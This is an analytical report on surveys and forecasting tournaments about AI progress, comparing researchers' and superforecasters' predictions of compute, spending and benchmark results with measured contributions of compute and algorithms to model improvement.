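Survey questions about drivers cover how much each input contributed to past progress, so the answers don't show whether scaling up is enough to reach a future goal or whether something else is needed. Suppose that more compute produced 80% of the improvement in AI since 2012, but that no amount of it would let a system keep learning from experience the way a new employee does. Scaling would then never produce a system that could replace that employee, even though compute had been by far the largest driver of progress.

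Someone could also, without contradiction, credit most past progress to ideas such as the Transformer and think that the field now has every idea it needs. That person would rate algorithms above compute as a driver of past progress and still say that scaling will be enough.

In the NLP survey, 57% agreed that recent developments in large-scale modelling were significant steps towards AGI, but only 17% agreed with the scaling statement. At least 40% of respondents, or about 130 people, must therefore have seen large models as significant progress towards AGI without believing that scaling was enough. The AGI statement does not mention compute by name, but labs were using their compute for large-scale modelling.

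Doubting that scaling is enough is also different from expecting slow progress. Labs have always changed their methods while scaling up compute, and they will probably continue to. A respondent could think that AGI was ten years away and still answer "very unlikely", because they expected two or three important inventions in that time.

### What counts as a current approach

Reports of the AAAI result often narrowed the question. Live Science described it as a question about large language models. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. Taken literally, the survey's phrase "current approaches" includes everything researchers were already doing in early 2025, so calling them all unlikely to reach AGI is a stronger claim than LeCun's. But language models were getting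 nearly all of the attention and money, so many respondents may well have had only them in mind.

Reasoning models make the phrase harder to interpret. Labs began releasing them in late 2024, while the AAAI panel was at work. Labs build them by further training a language model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. The model learns to write out long chains of steps before it answers. This looks like scaling a current approach, since all the parts were familiar and labs soon trained such models with much more compute. But the method was new and brought new abilities, so it also looks like the kind of advance the sceptics said was missing. AAAI's chapter on reasoning lists "large reasoning models" next to combinations of neural networks and symbolic AI as research that addresses the weaknesses of language models. Live Science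 similarly describes them as a promising way forward, not as part of the dead end.

People who write about the debate also differ on what counts as a current approach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the optimistic position as the view that current architectures are learning something general about intelligence if they have enough data and suitable "scaffolding", which includes tools and step-by-step reasoning. *Position* (2026), which favours AI agents as a route to AGI, contrasts them with scaling up a single model, which it expects to bring shrinking gains. A language model that writes code, runs it and checks the result therefore counts as a current approach under the first description but not under the second. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) avoids much of this problem by asking whether developers could reach broadly human-level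 AI by scaling "as well as refining and combining existing techniques". It notes substantial disagreement on that question, to which some of AAAI's 76% would probably have said yes.

The term "AGI" is just as vague. Rossi says in *Beyond big models* (Brodsky) that people mean different things by it. *Position* quotes a 2023 article in which Peter Norvig of Google and a co-author wrote that current language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Norvig also contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

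### Does progress since then count against the majority?

AI has improved quickly since the AAAI survey, and many of the reasons sceptics gave in early 2025 now look weak. By late 2026, models were completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, had told Live Science that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. Some respondents pointed to flat benchmark scores and the absence of GPT-5. Models have since largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, and OpenAI has released GPT-5 and GPT-6. Rossi's example, that models capable of olympiad mathematics still failed at simple arithmetic, is no longer much of an obstacle.

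This progress can be read as strong evidence against the majority view. The leading systems are still neural networks that labs train on huge amounts of data with growing compute, and reinforcement learning is decades old. These systems did not need symbolic AI for half of their reasoning. The sceptics may also have been judging older systems. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factuality, said in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags a year or two behind the technology.

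On the other reading, the majority may still be right, because they doubted that scaling would produce AGI and researchers don't agree that AGI has arrived. *Position* argued in May 2026 that very few would say it has. Much of the improvement also came from changes in method, including reinforcement learning on checkable problems and systems in which several agents use tools and check each other's work. When a model proves a theorem in a formal language, a symbolic program checks the proof. Physical work also remains a gap. AAAI's 2025 chapter on embodied AI concluded that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that there was no fundamental obstacle to doing so.

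Russell's deeper argument, which fits neither reading neatly, is that current models are large feedforward circuits, in which information passes once from input to output. He argues that such circuits represent many concepts badly, so they have to be enormous and still leave gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. More scale would shrink the gaps without closing them. But a reasoning model feeds each step it writes back into the network, so the process is no longer a single pass. Whether this shows that scaling is enough or that it needed an addition depends on what one already counted as a current approach.

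The first reading is more convincing about the "dead end", because systems that had reached one would not have improved this much with the same basic ingredients. The literal claim, that early-2025 methods would not reach AGI through scale alone, is almost impossible to test because labs changed the methods as they scaled. The NLP researchers' belief in explicit language structure is easier to judge. General-purpose models now translate, summarise and answer questions very well without a built-in grammar, and it is hard to name an important application that still needs one.

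## Panels asked to forecast compute and AI progress together, 2022–2026

Since 2022, three projects have collected predictions of both AI capabilities and the money, chips or electricity behind them. Most of the forecasts that can be checked so far were too low. The largest error was about money, with both superforecasters and experts predicting in 2022 that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost less than $200 million.

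### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, whose fields included AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change and existential risk. Participants debated in writing within teams and could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

Three of the 172 questions concerned inputs to AI progress. One asked how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another asked for the lowest retail price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor by the same dates. The third, on algorithms, asked how much training efficiency would improve over AlexNet's in classifying images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

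These questions roughly match three inputs to a model that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI" by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. She then forecast when a developer could afford it, given the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend and progress in algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' medians. The table adds later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

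| Input | Superforecasters, 2022 | Cotra | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 | $43–50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 |
| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | 0.55 years |
| Operations per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, raised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | Above all three figures by 2023 |
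| Time for the price of computing to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Time for the compute needed for a given result to halve | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 0.75 years |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The superforecasters' rates for spending and prices cover 2024 to 2050 and Cotra's start in 2025, so growth could still slow enough to make either forecast more accurate. The tournament also asked about retail prices, while Cotra's 2022 update accounted for large companies paying two to three times less than others for computing. She had also raised her 2020 figure because Nvidia's newer A100 chip did two to three times as much computing per dollar as its predecessor, and because labs had learned to use their chips more fully.

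Some participants started from bad data. One team reported that five of its eight members had used faulty figures for chip prices, which it blamed on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, they predicted future prices higher than those already available.

### The cost of the largest run

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on spending. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median for the end of 2024 as $60 million. The superforecasters' $35 million was probably already too low before the tournament closed, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022. Outsiders didn't yet know what OpenAI was spending, so some of the error for 2024 is excusable.

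The superforecasters and the experts both forecast much slower growth in spending than Epoch AI estimates. The superforecasters' 90% range implied that spending would rise by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' range implied 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of leading models rises 3.5-fold a year, an increase of 250%. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that both groups had put the most expensive run of 2030 at only about $100 million to $180 million. She expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

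Grok 4 allows a rough check of these forecasts. It took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, compared with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. If the price per operation fell after GPT-4 at the rate Epoch AI measures, Grok 4's compute cost between $300 million and $400 million in July 2025, roughly two to four times what the two groups expected for 2030. Cotra's $1 billion looks about three times too high for known models, but she was also counting unreleased models, which she expected to be larger.

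Multiplying spending by operations per dollar converts the forecasts into compute. For the end of 2024, the superforecasters' medians give 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than GPT-4's training had used two years earlier. For 2030, even $180 million at the prices they expected would buy 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which Grok 4 exceeded more than five years early.

The teams' written arguments help explain the low figures. Many forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. One team noted that on the 2018 trend, the largest run of 2021 should have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It concluded that costs seemed to have flattened. Others pointed to cost-cutting at technology companies or to a shortage of text for training larger language models.

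Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents made nearly the opposite mistake in 2018, when they expected the steep trend to last. The 2022 forecasters knew that the trend had broken, but some of them thought rapid growth had ended when it had only slowed.

Discussion doesn't seem to have helped. A reader of Cotra's post, citing the tournament report, pointed out that the experts began with much higher spending forecasts and lowered them after talking to others, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The experts were the better-informed side, and their revision made their spending forecasts less accurate. On existential risk, the tournament's main subject, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

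### An implied ranking of inputs

The superforecasters' rates imply that better algorithms would contribute more to progress than added compute, although the tournament didn't require anyone to rank the two. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 1.6 years, which adds 0.63 doublings of effective compute a year. Falling prices would add 0.24 and higher spending 0.12. On these numbers, algorithms would supply 63% of the growth in effective compute, falling prices 25% and higher spending 12%.

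The 63% probably overstates what the superforecasters believed about AI in general. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, and Cotra argued that researchers improve efficiency faster on such tasks than on broad ones like transformative AI. Hadshar's rough correction for this raised the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, within Cotra's range. Algorithms would then supply about half of the growth, still about three times as much as spending.

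The superforecasters were also too cautious about algorithms, though much less so than about spending. An Epoch AI analysis published after the tournament closed found that algorithmic progress had halved the compute needed for image classification about every 0.75 years, about twice as fast as the superforecasters predicted. Their predicted rate for spending was about a fifteenth of the rate Epoch AI now measures.

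Low expectations for compute explain only part of the superforecasters' doubts about AI. When Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model, the probability that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, mainly because of the spending forecast. With the same inputs, the probability by 2070 was 35%. But the superforecasters themselves put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at only 3.75%, with transformative AI defined in the tournament as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year. Most of them must have rejected the model's link between compute and economic transformation as well as its forecasts of compute.

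### How the same groups did on capabilities

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to what happened on four tests of AI. Three were benchmarks: MATH (competition problems for strong high-school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025.

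| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance each time. Superforecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH in a 2021 contest organised by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt. They predicted that the best model would score about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. The tournament opened that month, and superforecasters still underestimated later progress.

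Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Simply extending the current trend gave more accurate forecasts than the typical individual in either group. It would also have worked well for training costs, where Cotra's forecast of rapid growth was much closer to the outcome than the modest growth both groups forecast.

### Did the group that expected more compute forecast better?

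As a group, the experts expected more spending on compute than the superforecasters did, and they forecast capabilities better, with higher probabilities for the AI results that followed. They also expected general AI sooner. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives median probabilities of 45.5% among all experts and 20.5% among superforecasters that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

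But this is only one comparison between two groups. Even if the two kinds of accuracy were unrelated, the same group would be more accurate on both about half the time. Other differences between the groups, such as the experts' greater familiarity with AI research, could also explain the result.

Optimism about their own field may also explain why experts did better on the AI questions. On the tournament's climate questions, experts did worse than superforecasters. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, but it stayed at $7.50. If specialists generally expect fast progress in their own technology, they will forecast AI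 well and carbon capture badly, even if they understand compute no better than anyone else.

The comparison also mixes forecasts from different people. The $60 million median came from a sample of 14 to 19 experts, about a third of whom specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general. The benchmark probabilities came from domain experts, and only five to seven AI specialists answered the questions about inputs. The two groups' forecasts of spending growth were much closer to each other than to actual growth.

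Comparing individuals within a group would be more informative. If superforecasters who expected a $70 million training run also gave higher probabilities to the actual MATH score than those who expected $20 million, differences between superforecasters and experts could not explain the pattern. AI Impacts' published answers allow a related test on individual ESPAI respondents. However, a spending forecast doesn't directly measure how important the forecaster thinks compute is.

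### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which includes 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public, and 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The project is due to run for three years, long enough to show who forecasts well repeatedly.

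LEAP's questions about inputs cover industry totals instead of single training runs. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) also reports a forecast of $260 billion in private AI investment by 2030. These forecasts allow for much more growth than the 2022 tournament's figures did, but nobody can score them for several years.

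In the November and December 2025 survey wave, panelists forecast both infrastructure and coding ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the world's very large data centres to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts, and both figures fall within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108.

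The experts' infrastructure forecast looked reasonable, but their coding forecast was out of date almost immediately. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. Even so, experts had expected that score to take another five years.

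In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists said which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This question came closest to the one in the earlier surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lists it among the wave's topics, but the report's highlights do not rank compute, energy or algorithms.

The highlights give forecasts for METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Nearly all of the increase that the panel expected by the end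 of the year had happened within three weeks, and models have improved a good deal since.

Superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group on such questions. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years before the experts did. Assuming most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, superforecasters expected that agreement in 2047 and experts in 2050. LEAP's definition of AGI differs from the one used in 2022, so the dates are not directly comparable, but the change of order makes it harder to treat experts as believers in rapid progress and superforecasters as doubters.

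### Right about benchmarks, wrong about revenue

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were much more optimistic than either group in the 2022 tournament, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI reports that the survey had 421 participants, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

The forecasters' median predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were good overall. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were somewhat too optimistic about models' ability to fix software (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about their ability to use a computer (60% predicted, 72.6% actual). The largest miss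 was on cybersecurity competitions, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 275 of 413 ranked forecasters as having predicted after o3. They had an advantage, because 40% is easier to predict from 24% than from 2%.

Forecasters underestimated revenue, however. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even from that higher starting point, the threefold annual growth that many forecasters assumed would have produced only $19.2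 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

Revenue contributes to training indirectly, by helping to pay for compute and attracting investors who pay for more. Someone who used these revenue forecasts to predict how many chips labs could buy would probably have predicted too few, yet still forecast the resulting models' scores well. This may be because benchmark forecasters often extend a line through past scores without estimating the inputs. Errors may also cancel out, for instance when someone expects too little compute but too much improvement from each doubling of it.

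Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate overall. Cotra, whose spending forecasts had been far above those from the 2022 tournament, finished third. But she is one person, and AI Digest didn't ask participants how much compute they expected labs to use, so its results cannot show whether better compute forecasts helped anyone else.

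## Did researchers rate compute too low? Their answers against measured contributions

AI researchers did not rate compute's past contribution too low. They put compute or hardware first in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and compute also comes first in most measurements of past progress, although cheaper hardware does not. In 2022, however, they probably underestimated compute's future contribution. Fewer of them expected it to drive progress over the next decade than thought it had driven progress over the last, yet it seems to have supplied around half of the improvement in leading models since then, and possibly much more.

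### What to compare the answers with

The surveys asked about progress in general, but measuring progress requires a score, such as accuracy on a set of images. Researchers usually choose a target score and work out how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. They can then compare how many doublings of effective compute came from better methods and how many came from larger training runs.

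A fair comparison must also cover the same years and the same kind of input as the survey question. CSET asked about compute from any source, so its answers should be compared with growth in training compute, whereas AI Impacts asked only about hardware prices. What researchers expected in 2022 can be tested only with evidence from after 2022.

### Image recognition after AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained well-known image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times better over the same period.

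The 44-fold gain depends partly on training choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. A smoother training schedule for the newer networks also often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

By 2018, algorithmic efficiency had improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in training compute and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Compute accounted for 18 of the 23 doublings, or about 80%. With Epoch AI's lower figure for the largest runs, the share would be 75%. But Moore's law would have supplied only three of those 18 doublings. Better algorithms contributed between four and five doublings, which is more than cheaper hardware did but much less than the growth in spending.

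Hernandez and Brown thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low, because their method starts from a network that can already do the task. It leaves out the ideas that first made the result possible, which they suggested could be worth another factor of 100 or more. An extra factor of 100 would reduce compute's share to 62%. They also reported that most researchers they had talked to found the 44-fold gain surprisingly high, which means those researchers had been underrating algorithms rather than compute.

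The share of progress attributed to algorithms also changed over time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributed 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNeXt to algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement between ResNeXt and a later network, BiT-L.

### Splitting the credit for language models

Erdil and Besiroglu divided the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. Suppose a model scores 40 points on a test. More compute alone would raise the score to 55, a better algorithm alone to 50, and both together to 80. If compute comes first, it adds 15 points and the algorithm then adds 25. If the algorithm comes first, it adds 10 and compute then adds 30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which gives compute 22.5 points and the algorithm 17.5, or 56% and 44% of the gain.

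In this example, 15 of the 40 points appear only when compute and the algorithm are combined. The method splits those points equally between the two, which is a reasonable convention rather than an empirical finding.

AI Impacts instead asked about lost progress. In the example, removing the extra compute loses 30 of the 40 points (75%), and removing the better algorithm loses 25 (63%). A perfectly informed respondent could therefore give answers well above the Shapley shares.

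Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data and its publication date. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the compute used for training grew about a million-fold, so compute supplied 58% of the combined doublings.

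Scaling had a larger role when measured with Shapley values, accounting for between 60% and 95% of the improvement in performance. The table shows the split for four pairs of models. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) read text one piece at a time, and LSTMs are RNNs with better memory.

| Earlier and later model | Larger models | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
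| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |

Algorithms get only a fifth of the credit for the step from LSTMs to the Transformer, the best-known algorithmic advance of the period, because the formula assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate. This row therefore reflects two years of average progress, not the Transformer's own effect. Ho and colleagues estimated that effect separately and found it equivalent to using about seven times as much compute, with a range of 3 to 46.

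The 22,000-fold figure is also an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Labs tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs together, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill later argued that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. Compute's share of the doublings would then rise to 64%.

### Computing and researchers in the wider field

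These studies leave out researchers, whom both AI Impacts and CSET asked about. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, included them in a standard formula from economics:

research output = productivity × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from US data on research organisations, which spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. In this formula, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling computing raises it by only 15%. Yet they consider Moore's law the main driver of progress, because computing has grown much faster than the workforce. At one doubling every two years, computing grows 32-fold in a decade, which is enough to double output. The number of researchers would have to grow 2.4-fold in that time to have the same effect.

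The formula fits the growth in AI papers and patents over several decades reasonably well, but benchmark scores have improved faster than it predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk think this may be because AI's share of all computing has risen, whereas they assumed it was constant. The exponents also describe research organisations in general. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the same proportions would imply a wage bill of about $40 billion for those three months, far more than any AI company pays. (Some of that compute serves customers, but the mismatch is too large for that to explain.)

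This is the comparison most favorable to respondents who gave hardware prices a high number, because Douglas and Verstyuk measured computing across the US economy, where nearly all the growth came from falling prices. Even so, if computing had ended up at a quarter of its actual level, as in AI Impacts' question with unchanged spending, output would have been 24% lower. The median respondent in 2022 said 60%. Halving the number of researchers would have reduced output by 43%, while the median respondent said 25%.

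### Leading models since 2022

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, to separate the effects of training compute, progress shared by the whole field, and each developer's own methods. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Its share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best early model in their data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best late model.

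Compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Llama 2 70B is a questionable starting point because GPT-4, released a few months earlier, used about 26 times as much compute. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also questionable. It is an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as Grok 4, the largest known training run.

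If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute grew at most 24-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. With the effect sizes that Mertens and colleagues estimated, a 24-fold increase would still have contributed more than shared algorithmic progress, about 1.6 times as much, or 61% of their combined effect. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from the outside estimates, scaling remained the largest source of improvement among the top models.

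Across all 809 models, compute accounted for only 32% of the differences in performance. Most survey respondents work with models far below the top, so they could reasonably consider compute less important than someone at a leading lab would.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper compares models of different sizes from the same generation of Llama, because they share a training method. It finds that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year, which would add 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed constant. Under the same formula, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 units, so the two contributions are about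 equal.

That result rests on only three generations of Llama, and the reduction ranges from none to 50-fold a year depending on the generation. Other work doesn't narrow this range much. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it supplies 59% of the doublings at the low estimate and 28% at the high one.

### The falling price of a fixed result

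Algorithms contribute more when progress is measured by the falling cost of existing AI capabilities. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. They used only such models, which removed most of the effect of increasing competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices to remove the effect of better chips. This left a threefold improvement a year, which they attribute to algorithms. On a log scale, that is between half and two thirds of the total fall.

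Epoch AI's more recent estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the cost of computing, so cheaper hardware could explain about a sixth of the decline. They did not divide the rest between algorithms and competition, but they suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when a level of performance is new. That would fit their finding that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

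Prices are an uncertain guide to technical progress, though. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, adjusted for quality, they had roughly halved each year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed that yearly rate by two thirds. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more text to reach an answer. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that running a benchmark on the newest models cost as much as before or more, because users used the efficiency gains to get better answers.

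Someone who takes progress to mean small, cheap models matching last year's best will credit algorithms, while someone who takes it to mean new records will credit compute. AI Impacts let respondents use whichever meaning came naturally to them.

### Why there is no single true share

Even with perfect data, the split would depend on how one counts algorithms that help only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together reduced the compute needed about 8-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested raised the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

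Most of the missing gain depended on scale. An LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the scale of 2023 training runs, the extrapolated reduction in compute is 352-fold from an early version of the Transformer and 3,360-fold from all improvements together. On a log scale, 88% of that total came from the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data, both of which help more as compute grows. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

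If these figures are right and training compute grew a million-fold, algorithms account for 37% of the doublings if they get credit for every efficiency gain, and 4% if compute gets credit for the gains that depend on scale. Further measurement would not settle which share is correct, because the Transformer and the compute were both necessary.

The measured pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a lab that trains one fixed Transformer design with more compute each year. The design's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

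Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. An improvement that matters at scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so a lab without enough compute could overlook it. To calculate a Shapley value, researchers have to imagine the same algorithms with much less compute, but without the extra compute, some of those algorithms might never have been found.

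Data and compute are also hard to separate, because training on twice as much data takes twice as much compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute grows about 5-fold a year and datasets 2.5-fold. On these numbers, more than half of the growth in compute, on a log scale, comes from training on more data. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study counts larger datasets as scaling and better ones as algorithmic progress, whereas CSET combined "more or better data" into one factor, so the two sets of categories can't be matched exactly.

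Finally, a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model then looks very efficient, because its compute total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate.

### Looking back: compute got its due

CSET's respondents rated compute highest for the decade before 2022, which matches the measured contributions for language models and for the largest training runs. Whether the ranking holds for image recognition is less clear, because algorithms mattered more in the early years.

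Researchers are more likely to have underrated algorithms. Algorithms ranked last among CSET's five factors, although by most counts they supplied between a fifth and two fifths of the doublings. The surprise at Hernandez and Brown's findings in 2020 also suggests underrating. But a respondent who credited compute with every gain that depends on scale could reasonably rank algorithms last, so the ranking isn't clearly a mistake either.

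The AI Impacts answers were too high for hardware, at least for respondents who had leading models in mind. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figures give about 20 doublings from compute and 14 from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. If training compute had doubled only half as many times, 29% of all the doublings would have been lost. The same change for algorithms would have lost 21%. The slower fall in hardware prices that AI Impacts described would have removed only about 5% if labs had still spent the same amount. Respondents' median estimates of the loss in 2022 were 60% for hardware and 50% for algorithms. The 5% figure ignores the experiments that more expensive hardware would have prevented, but those would have to account for nearly all of the gap between 5% and 60% for the hardware answer to be right.

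Among the questions about compute itself, the best evidence that researchers rated it too low comes from 2018. Nearly half of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents thought that unlimited compute would less than double the rate of progress. In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, 32 times as much compute is enough to double research output, so unlimited compute would more than double it. But the formula describes gradual growth, and nobody has tested it on a sudden, enormous increase, so researchers may well have been right that ideas would run short first.

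### Looking ahead: too little from compute so far

Researchers gave compute less weight when asked about the future. Just over a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked faster hardware. In CSET's survey, compute fell from first place for past progress to fourth for future progress, while algorithms rose from last to first. NLP researchers also ranked scaling behind new ways of defining tasks.

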